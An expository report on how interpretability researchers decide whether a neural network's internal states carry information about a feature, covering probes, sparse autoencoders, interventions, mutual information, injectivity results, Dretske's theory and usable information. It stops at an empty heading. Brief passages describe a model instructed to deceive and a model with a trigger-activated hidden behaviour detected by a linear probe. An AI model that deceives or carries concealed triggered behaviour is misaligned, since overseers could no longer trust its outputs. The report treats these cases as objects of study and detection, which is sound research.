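# When does a neural network carry information about a feature? The criteria, the role of the decoder, and whether the answer is objective

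## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, in which each layer computes with the numbers produced by the layer before it. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody decides what a particular unit should respond to, so finding out what a trained network has learned requires interpreting the numbers inside it. Researchers usually report that some part of the network "encodes", "represents" or "carries information about" something outside it. They have made such claims about the sentiment of a text, the grammatical category of a word, the position of a piece on a game board and the truth of a statement. They have not agreed on what would make such a claim true, or on whether its truth depends on who makes it.

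### What "layer 15 encodes sentiment" leaves out

"Layer 15 encodes sentiment" is shorthand for a more complicated experimental result, though it reads like a report of where something is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which Bürger and colleagues (2024) gave true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and recorded the values of its units at intermediate layers. They then trained a classifier to predict from those values alone whether a statement was true. Using the values from layer 12, it classified 94% of the statements in a test set correctly. The usual short form, "Layer 12 encodes truth", omits four things that a reader needs in order to know what the experimenters found.

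One is the decoder, the procedure that turned the values into a guess. Bürger and colleagues used a linear classifier, which, after some preprocessing, takes a weighted sum of the values and compares it with a threshold. Such classifiers did worse on later layers, and *Understanding Large Language Models* leaves the reason open. A linear classifier would score badly whether the later layers had lost the information about truth or held it in a form that no weighted sum can separate.

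The short form also omits the inputs. The test set contained unambiguous truths and lies, so the classifier may not be as accurate on vague statements or statements in another format. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued that large language models do represent truth linearly, but acknowledged that critics had shown that earlier classifiers of this kind failed to generalise in basic ways. They responded in part with transfer experiments, training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on others. A classifier that fails such a test may have learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in its training data.

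A decoder's accuracy also needs a baseline to be compared with. Random guessing is a weak one, even though 94% looks impressive beside the 50% that guessing would score if half the statements were false. Some researchers use a second language model, called a *verbalizer*, as the decoder and have it describe the first model's internal states in words. The obvious baseline is then the same verbalizer given only the text that the first model was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) made this comparison and found that, for some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the text already revealed.

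The 94% accuracy also doesn't show whether the network uses what the classifier finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layers, a linear classifier could easily read the count from the values for the image patches that showed the objects, but swapping those values for others had little effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping the values for the same patches could flip the answer, even though the classifier could barely read the count from them.

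### Internal states and features

An *internal state* consists of the values of some of a network's units while it processes an input. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, chose the term because it is neutral about whether the state deserves the name "representation". In a language model, which reads text as a sequence of words and word fragments (*tokens*), the state under study is usually a list of a few thousand numbers at one layer and one token. Calling this state "layer 15" leaves out the token and wrongly suggests that layer 15 computed everything found there. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes up through the network, so what a researcher finds at layer 15 may have arrived unchanged from layer 3 or from the input itself.

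In this report, a *feature* is a property of the input or of the world that an internal state is said to carry information about. The literature uses the term less consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects that interpretability researchers call features, all of them parts of the model, including directions in the space of internal states and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure inside the model that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Under their definition, nobody could discover that a network has a feature but never uses it, though whether this happens should be an empirical question.

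The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* describes how two founding papers of the field use the word "feature" inconsistently. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly used it for things inside the network, connected to one another by weights, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features". Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used it for things that neurons detect, such as the colour red, and sometimes for the neurons and directions that detect them. Philosophers call the thing inside a system that does the representing the *vehicle* of a representation, and what the representation is about its *content*. On a map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the territory. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) credits Williams (2024) with identifying that talk of features shifts between vehicle and content.

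Content and vehicles need to be kept apart because different evidence bears on each. One question about content is whether a network responds to dogs or only to fluffy things. A question about vehicles is whether the response sits in single neurons, in linear subspaces (particular weighted sums of the units) or in nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) presents these three as the main rival hypotheses. Answering one question can leave the other unanswered. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but still argue over whether its content is "frog food" or "small moving object".

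The claim that a state carries information about a feature relates a possible vehicle, the state, to a possible content, the feature. Many philosophers think that carrying information is not enough for representation, which must also meet conditions about specificity, function and the possibility of error.

### Decoders, probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A *decoder* is any procedure that takes an internal state and returns a guess about a feature. Somebody has to choose it, along with the feature, the data and the score that counts as success; that person is the *interpreter*. The choice can matter a great deal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sort decoders into four families: linear maps (with a constant added), linear maps followed by a simple nonlinear function, procedures that search for the sparsest explanation of the state,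 and all functions whatever. They grade a decoder $\psi$ on a numerical feature $f$ by the share of its variance that the guess explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\psi(h))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

Here $h$ is the internal state. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Suppose two features are independent, have equal variance, are never negative and are zero on most inputs, and a single unit holds their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is half of $h$ plus a constant. Its error, $(f_1+f_2)/2$ minus that constant, has half the variance of $f_1$, so $R^2$ is 1/2. A decoder that can treat positive and negative values differently does far better on the same unit. It reads a positive value as $f_1$ and a negative value as $-f_2$, and is wrong only when both features are present. As the features become rarer,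 its $R^2$ approaches 1, while the best linear $R^2$, as Shi and colleagues report, stays at 1/2.

A *probe* is a small decoder that the interpreter trains on labelled internal states. She runs the network on many inputs, stores the states, labels each with the value of the feature, trains the probe on some of the labelled states and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are the numbers it learns and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was a linear probe applied after some preprocessing. Barez and colleagues point out that high accuracy is evidence that the information is there, but low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too simple.

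A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the usual form it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}},$$

and training makes $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$ as small as possible on average. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity. The first term of the loss rewards a faithful copy of the state; the second penalises the use of many entries at once, with $\lambda$ setting the price. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is one entry, a *dictionary feature*, and the matching number in $z$ gives its strength on the current input. A dictionary feature is a candidate vehicle. It comes without a name, and the interpreter supplies one afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs on which it is strong. With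 a probe she picks the content first and searches for a vehicle; here she does it the other way round.

Probes and autoencoders only read a network's internal states. An *intervention* changes an internal state directly and lets the computation continue, so that the researcher can compare the result with the undisturbed network's output. She may subtract part of the state, or replace that part with the corresponding part from a run on a different input.

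Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied all these tools to a single probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive, had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, and applied a linear probe for truth to its state at layer 20. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 dictionary features to break that state into parts. They ranked the dictionary features by how much weight the probe gave them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about one entry in eight. Subtracting dictionary features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Subtracting equally large sets that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and subtracting random sets flipped 1%. The gap between the shared and probe-only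 sets narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the lists were made from one half of the statements and tested on the other. This is one probe in one model, and the held-out difference is modest, but much of what the probe was reading appears to have had little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

### Entropy and mutual information

The oldest precise meaning of "carries information" comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a variable $X$ whose value $x$ occurs with probability $p(x)$,

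$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.469 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

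$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z).$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known. The measure is symmetric, so $Z$ provides as much information about $X$ as $X$ does about $Z$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The formula depends only on probabilities, with no term for a decoder or for effort, so a relation that is very hard to work out counts as much as an obvious one. For a neural network, the probabilities come from the inputs that the interpreter decides to consider.

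### Two small networks

Two toy networks make the differences between the criteria easy to check by hand. Each network's input contains $Y$ and $K$, the results of two independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. The question is whether an internal state carries information about $Y$.

Network A has two units. One holds $K$ and the other holds $Y \text{ XOR } K$, which is 1 when $Y$ and $K$ differ and 0 when they agree. The next layer takes the XOR of the two units to recover $Y$, which the network outputs.

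| $Y$ | First unit: $K$ | Second unit: $Y$ XOR $K$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Network B has one unit, $U$, which equals $Y$ 90% of the time. The mismatches occur at random, regardless of the value of $Y$. The network does not use $U$ to compute its output.

In both cases the uncertainty about $Y$ at the start is 1 bit. For A, the two units together fix $Y$ completely, so no uncertainty remains:

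$$I(Y;\text{state of A}) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

For B, someone who sees $U$ still faces a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is that of the nine-in-ten coin:

$$H(Y\mid U) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469,$$

$$I(Y;U) \approx 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

A guess that is right 90% of the time corresponds to just over half a bit. Network A carries more information about $Y$ than network B does when measured by mutual information, but other criteria will rank them differently.

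Neither unit of A by itself carries any information about $Y$. In the two rows of the table where the first unit is 0, $Y$ is 0 once and 1 once, and the same holds for every other value of either unit. Cryptographers call this arrangement a one-time pad. $K$ is the key, the second unit is the encrypted message, and A stores both. If this network has a vehicle for $Y$, it is the pair of units.

The content is harder to determine. The pair carries 1 bit about $Y$, but it also carries 1 bit about $K$ and 1 bit about whether the two coins agree, and mutual information gives no reason to say that the state is about one of these rather than the others. The answer also depends on the choice of inputs. If the interpreter happened to collect only inputs with $K$ equal to 0, the second unit would match $Y$ every time, and she would conclude that this unit alone carries the full bit about $Y$.

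### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, set out to classify the ways their fields talk about representations. They begin with four properties that an internal state may have: it may carry information about the world, the information may be relevant to the system's goals, it may be in a format that further processing could exploit, and the system may use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a rat searching a maze for food may have a state from which the texture of the walls is easy to read, although texture is irrelevant to finding the food. The signals that leave the retina carry information the animal needs about which object is in view, but in a form that takes much more processing to exploit.

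They build three levels out of the four properties. At Level 1, *representations as information*, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. At Level 2, *representations as usable*, the information must bear on a goal, have a usable format, or both. Their standard example is linear decoding. An interpreter who fits a linear probe is guessing both which feature matters to the system and what the system could read. If the probe fails, she cannot tell from the failure alone which guess was wrong. At Level 3, *representations as used*, the state must affect what happens downstream. Neuroscientists say that MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex, represents the direction of motion partly because manipulating MT changes the monkey's decisions about that direction.

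The levels roughly match the positions on carried information. The view that statistical dependence is enough belongs to Level 1. *Usable information*, which counts only what a limited decoder can extract, belongs to Level 2, and causal tests belong to Level 3. Theories of content are harder to place because error is central to them, and Baker and colleagues find a role for misrepresentation at both Levels 2 and 3. Misrepresentation has no role at Level 1, where a brain state that responds to both faces and face-like electrical outlets correctly represents "face or outlet".

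Baker and colleagues say that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct", and a state can satisfy a later level without satisfying an earlier one. For example, imagining a route it has never taken may help an animal plan, although nothing in the present world corresponds to that route. On this account, researchers who work at different levels often have different projects rather than different views of what representation is. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. The poll was small and informal, but nobody claimed to publish at a higher level than they think. One explanation is that claims at the higher levels take more work to establish.

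Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the internal state up to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. The scale grades how much a researcher can claim from a result, and a modest claim may be all that the job needs. Barez and colleagues describe such a job. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a language model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. A simple linear probe on the model's internal states distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones, scoring over 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. An operator who wants a warning can install that probe without knowing whether the model itself uses the direction that the probe reads.

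## The view that statistical dependence is enough

On the simplest view, an internal state carries information about a feature whenever the two are statistically dependent, and mutual information measures how much. Because mutual information depends only on probabilities, two interpreters who use different tools but the same probabilities must get the same number.

### The case for the view

The number also stays the same when the state is re-encoded reversibly. Multiplying every unit by 100 or rotating the axes changes how the state looks, but not what an observer with unlimited abilities could learn from it. In network A, replacing the pair ($K$, $Y$ XOR $K$) with ($K$, $Y$) would leave the 1 bit about $Y$ unchanged. Researchers rarely know in advance what format a trained network uses, so a measure that doesn't depend on the format is useful. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural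 Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) lists this invariance and the meaningful units among the measure's advantages.

Processing cannot create mutual information either. Suppose a network computes a state $Z$ from an input $X$, and $Z$ depends on the feature $Y$ only through $X$. The *data processing inequality* then holds:

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X).$$

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $Y$ in two ways:

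$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X\mid Z).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who knows $X$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $Z$. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(Y;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(Y;X)$. The two are equal when $Z$ preserves all the information in $X$ about $Y$.

For a network whose layers have states $T_1, T_2, \dots$, the same argument applies at every step:

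$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;T_1) \ge I(Y;T_2) \ge \dots$$

A layer can keep or lose information about a feature, but it cannot add any. If a linear probe does better at a later layer than at an earlier one, the later layer has made the information easier for a linear probe to read, but has not increased the amount. The inequality applies only if $T_1$ includes everything that the first layer passes on, which in a language model means the states at all tokens. The state at a single token can gain information in later layers, because those layers copy information to it from other tokens.

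A decoder is one more step of processing, so its guess cannot carry more information about the feature than the state it reads. When a decoder succeeds on new inputs, the information must have been in the state, however large the decoder is.

### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this reasoning into an account of what probes are for. They took the goal to be an estimate of $I(Y;Z)$, where $Y$ is a linguistic label, such as a word's part of speech, and $Z$ is the internal state for that word. Nobody knows the true probabilities $p(y\mid z)$, but a probe supplies its own, $q(y\mid z)$. The probe's average loss, the *cross-entropy* $H_q(Y\mid Z) = -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(Y\mid Z)]$, has two parts:

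$$H_q(Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\big].$$

The KL divergence in the second part measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. It follows that

$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid Z).$$

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter one. In network B, whose unit matches $Y$ 90% of the time, a probe that assigns 90% probability to the unit's value has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits and gives the correct estimate of 0.531 bits. A probe that assigns it only 80% probability is equally accurate, but its cross-entropy is 0.522 bits, so its estimate is only 0.478 bits.

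Many researchers preferred small probes because they worried that a large one might learn the task instead of revealing what the states hold. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction. They argue that if the goal is to measure mutual information, learning to predict the label from the states is the same as showing that the states carry information about it. They therefore recommend the best-performing probe, whatever its size.

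They tried this on the multilingual version of BERT, a language model that gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. For comparison they used fastText, which gives a word the same list wherever it occurs. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. BERT's states gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than fastText's lists in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the best probe for BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and the best probe for fastText left 0.23 bits.

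The Turkish result can't be a correct comparison of mutual information if, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, BERT never produces the same state for two different words in context. The state then determines the word, and the word determines its fastText list, so by the data processing inequality BERT's states must carry at least as much information about the feature as the fastText lists do. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative differences to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set. Their numbers therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can learn from each kind of representation. They urge researchers to define this "ease of extraction" rigorously, but do not attempt it.

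### Different inputs, different states

The assumption that BERT's states are unique also leads to the main objection to the whole view. A function is *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. When a layer is injective, its state determines the input, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;Z) \ge I(Y;X).$$

The layer carries exactly as much information about $Y$ as the input does, for every feature $Y$. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that if mutual information is the criterion, searching for syntax in BERT's states is pointless, because the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. Even a perfect probe would only reveal something about the language, not the network.

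Their informal argument for uniqueness was that two lists of real numbers are very unlikely to coincide. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this claim for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for models that generate text. ("Decoder" in that name is unrelated to the sense used here.) They showed that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different final states at their last tokens. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and components that are *real-analytic*, which means that a power series describes them exactly near every point. It also assumes that the initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution and that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

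The proof starts with two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$d(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution lands in such a set with probability zero. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that cause any collision still form a set of measure zero. Gradient descent has probability zero of moving the weights into this set, because each step may stretch and bend the space of weights but does not flatten a region with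 volume into a set with none.

Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same initial list of numbers. The theorem also ignores the rounding that real computers do, so experiments are needed to check whether it holds in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two states closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose states were most alike, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models.

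The theorem also covers untrained networks. A transformer with random weights cannot write a sentence, but it carries as much information about a statement's truth as a trained model or the printed statement does. By this criterion, "Layer 12 encodes truth" is correct, but the same claim would be equally correct of layer 1 or of the random network. Linear classifiers did worse on the later layers of Llama-3-8B, but by this criterion those layers had lost no information. Nikolaou and colleagues make the general claim that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing."

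The criterion still distinguishes some states from others. In a decoder-only model, the state at one token depends only on the text up to that token, so it carries no information about a coin toss reported later. But the criterion does not distinguish one whole layer from another, or a trained network from an untrained one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built a decoder that recovers the prompt using the network's weights and one layer's states at every token. Starting at the first position, it tries vocabulary items until one produces the observed state, then keeps that item and moves to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in about 28 seconds each. Recovery from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

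This decoder includes a working copy of the network it decodes, which is acceptable if decoders have no limits. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard. Transformers are not strictly invertible, because components such as normalisation layers map different lists of numbers to the same list, but they are invertible on the inputs they actually receive. The paper counts a model as invertible if somebody can find the inverting function in practice, which depends on what decoders people can build.

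### Infinite information, bins and noise

Continuous inputs, such as sounds and images, cause a different difficulty. Suppose $X$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit simply holds $X$. Reading the unit to one decimal place provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits about $X$, and each further decimal place provides another 3.32 without limit, so the mutual information is infinite. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, point out that this is generally true of a continuous input and a continuous hidden unit, unless the network itself adds noise. With a finite list of $N$ equally likely inputs, the mutual information is finite but useless for comparisons, because any injective layer carries $\log_2 N$ bits about the input, whatever its weights.

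This problem arose in a dispute over how networks learn. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated the information that small networks carried about 4,096 equally likely inputs. They sorted each unit's value into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and computed mutual information from the bins. In their estimates, hidden layers first gained information about the input and later lost some, and many took this "compression" as a possible explanation of why networks generalise. As Goldfeld and colleagues observe, the true mutual information in such a network is constant at the full 12 bits of the input, so the rise and fall had to come from the binning. With smaller bins, the estimates approached 12 bits.

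Saxe and colleagues showed how the binning produced the fall. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grew during training, most values crowded into the two end bins, and a unit whose values fall in only two bins carries about 1 bit. With ReLU, which flattens out on one side only, the fall disappeared. They call binning "somewhat arbitrary" because the network contains no bins, and they describe networks that compute the same output from every input but are assigned different values for information.

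One remedy is to make the noise part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement, which makes the mutual information finite and sensitive to the weights. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly changed the average number of errors (51 against 50), while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. The mutual information then depends on the distances between hidden states, because nobody can reliably distinguish two inputs whose states are closer together than the scale of the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier binned estimates had also been tracking how inputs from the same class cluster.

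Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, studied networks whose units can take only a limited number of values, so they could compute mutual information exactly. They used low precision because at high precision almost nothing is lost and the exact value is uninformative. They also confirmed that different ways of binning can support opposite conclusions about compression. Both remedies give well-defined answers, but for networks designed to be noisy or coarse.

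Mutual information can still be finite and meaningful. A feature with two values has at most 1 bit of entropy, so no state can carry more than 1 bit about it. Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), treats information about class labels as estimable with a flexible enough estimator, but calls estimating information about the input of a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile". A flexible estimator for labels is usually a trained decoder, so measuring this information usually requires a decoder even though defining it does not.

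The measure's insensitivity to format also has a drawback. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, consider training networks to optimise a quantity built from mutual information. They object that invertible re-encodings leave this quantity unchanged, so it misses properties of what the network has learned. For example, a later layer that can only take weighted sums can recover $Y$ from a state that contains $Y$, but not from one that contains $Y$ XOR $K$ instead.

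### The computer and its case

Critics of the definition have raised a similar objection about physical objects in general. Suppose a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and saves the object's position. Over many trials with the object in different places, the computer's memory depends strongly on that position. But light from the object also falls on the computer's case, where a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Anyone able to read all these tiny changes could work out where the object was. The case may therefore carry as much information about the position as the memory does, yet few people would say that the case knows where the object is.

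Mutual information can also fail to reflect learning. A computer that examines its own processor under an electron microscope and draws a circuit diagram seems to be learning about itself. But its mutual information with itself equals its own entropy before, during and after the examination, just as a rock's mutual information with itself equals the rock's entropy.

A defender of the bare definition can accept that the computer's case has knowledge of the object. On this view, knowledge in the most basic sense is mutual information, and richer kinds need further definitions built on it. For example, a defender could call information accessible with respect to a goal if having it makes the system better at reaching the goal. Only the computer's information about the object, not the case's, is accessible in this sense. This keeps the basic definition simple, but anyone who wants to distinguish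 the computer from its case must now explain what counts as a goal, and the critics were already asking for that explanation.

One can also dispute how much information the case carries. Light from everywhere else in the container also strikes it, and to an observer who doesn't know about that other light, it hides the object's imprint much as an unknown key hides an encrypted message. The case may therefore carry a great deal of information for one observer and almost none for another. For the self-examining computer, the defender can measure the mutual information between its memory and its processor, which does grow.

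### What the receiver already knows

The best-known philosophical theory of information made room for such differences between observers from the start. Fred Dretske set it out in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised it. He regards information as objective: it was in the world before there were minds, and a signal carries it whether or not anyone can extract it. Nevertheless his definition mentions a receiver. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

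$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities.

Dretske's definition applies to a particular signal, whereas mutual information is an average over all signals. The definition is also much stricter. The unit in network B carries 0.531 bits about $Y$ but never carries the information that $Y$ is 1, because the unit's value never makes that certain. Dretske insists on certainty partly so that information survives copying. If a probability of 0.91 were enough, a copy of a copy could fail to carry information about the original even though each copying step met the standard. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, Suppes considered the certainty requirement a mistake, though not a fatal one. Dretske also requires a lawful connection, so a correlation that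 appears only because of the inputs an interpreter happened to collect would not count.

The book's example of $k$ at work is a shell game with four shells and one peanut. Two people know that the peanut is under one of the shells, and both see that shell 3 is empty. For someone who knows nothing else, the number of possibilities falls from four to three:

$$\log_2 4 - \log_2 3 \approx 0.415 \text{ bits}.$$

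Someone who already knows that shells 1 and 2 are empty goes from two possibilities to one:

$$\log_2 2 - \log_2 1 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The information differs in content as well as amount. For the second person, the empty shell carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4. For the first, it only raises the probability that the peanut is there from 1/4 to 1/3.

Dretske calls $k$ a "minor concession" to the way people talk about information, and he thinks we can eliminate it by applying the definition again to whatever the receiver learned earlier. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* suggests treating the whole series of uncovered shells as a single signal. Shells 1, 2 and 3 together carry 2 bits and locate the peanut for anyone who knows the rules of the game. This removes most of the receiver's knowledge from the description, but it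 doesn't settle how much information shell 3 carries by itself. That amount still depends on what the receiver already knows, even if it is an objective fact for each receiver.

The encrypted unit in network A works in the same way. It carries nothing about $Y$ to a receiver who does not know the key and 1 bit to a receiver who does:

$$I(Y;\,Y \text{ XOR } K) = 0, \qquad I(Y;\,Y \text{ XOR } K \mid K) = 1.$$

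The difference disappears when we ask about both units together, as it does when we consider all three shells together. The program that recovered prompts from GPT-2 Small likewise needed the network's weights. But $k$ covers only what a receiver knows, and Dretske's definition, like Shannon's, doesn't limit what she can work out from that knowledge.

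## The view that information is relative to a limited decoder

RSA, a common encryption scheme, lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key. An eavesdropper who has the encrypted message and the public key could recover the text if she had unlimited time to compute. The encrypted message therefore carries as much mutual information about the sender's plans as the text does, but in practice she learns almost nothing from it. Unlike a receiver who lacks the key to a one-time pad, she already has everything that determines the text and lacks only the computing power to recover it.

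*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that takes computing power into account by making the amount of information in a state depend on which decoders are available to read it. Cryptographers had already done something similar when they began to define security against adversaries with limited resources.

### Usable information

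The interpreter first chooses a set of decoders $\mathcal{V}$, the *predictive family*. Each decoder $f$ takes a state $z$ and returns a probability for every value of the feature, written $f[z]$. It also returns probabilities when given no state, written $f[\varnothing]$. Xu and colleagues impose one condition, *optional ignorance*. If any decoder in the family returns some set of probabilities, the family must also contain a decoder that returns those probabilities for every state and when given no state. Linear probes meet the condition because a probe whose weights are all zero returns the same probabilities for every state.

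The remaining uncertainty about a feature $Y$, given the state $Z$, is the lowest expected log loss that decoders in the family can reach or approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\big].$$

The uncertainty without the state, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)$, has the same definition with $f[\varnothing]$ in place of $f[Z]$. Usable information is the difference:

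$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z).$$

Optional ignorance ensures that usable information is never negative, because a decoder given the state can always ignore it and make the best blind guess. It also ensures that usable information is zero when the state and the feature are independent.

Adding decoders to the family never raises either loss, but it can shrink the difference between them, which is the usable information. Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin toss and the state always equals $Y$. The family contains one decoder that gives 90% probability to the value it reads from the state, one that always gives 90% to heads, and one that always gives 90% to tails. Without the state, the lowest available loss is 1.737 bits, because no decoder gives heads and tails 50% each. With the state, the loss is 0.152 bits. Usable information is therefore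 1.585 bits, more than the coin's 1 bit of uncertainty, and adding a decoder that always gives 50% to each side reduces it to 0.848 bits. Ordinary probes have a constant term that lets them match the feature's overall frequencies, so their usable information never exceeds mutual information, and enlarging the family never reduces it.

When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, the best one returns the true probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information. The best decoder in a smaller family may return different probabilities, which increases its loss. Pimentel and colleagues treated this extra loss as an error in estimating mutual information. Xu and colleagues count it as uncertainty that decoders in the family cannot remove. This gives one exact meaning to "ease of extraction", which Pimentel and colleagues wanted defined.

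Another choice of family leads to a familiar score. Let the feature be a number, and let each decoder predict a normal distribution with variance 1/2 whose mean $\phi(z)$ is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant. With natural logarithms, the log loss is the squared error plus a constant:

$$-\ln f[z](y) = (y-\phi(z))^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\pi.$$

The constant cancels in the subtraction. The best blind guess is the average of $Y$, whose expected squared error is the variance, so

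$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \min_{\phi}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\phi(Z))^2\big] = R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Here $R^2$ is the score of the best linear probe. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a study of forecasting, omits the variance and uses $R^2$ itself as the measure. It also calls usable information "representation-dependent by construction", meaning that the result depends on the format of the state, whereas mutual information does not.

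### The two small networks under different decoders

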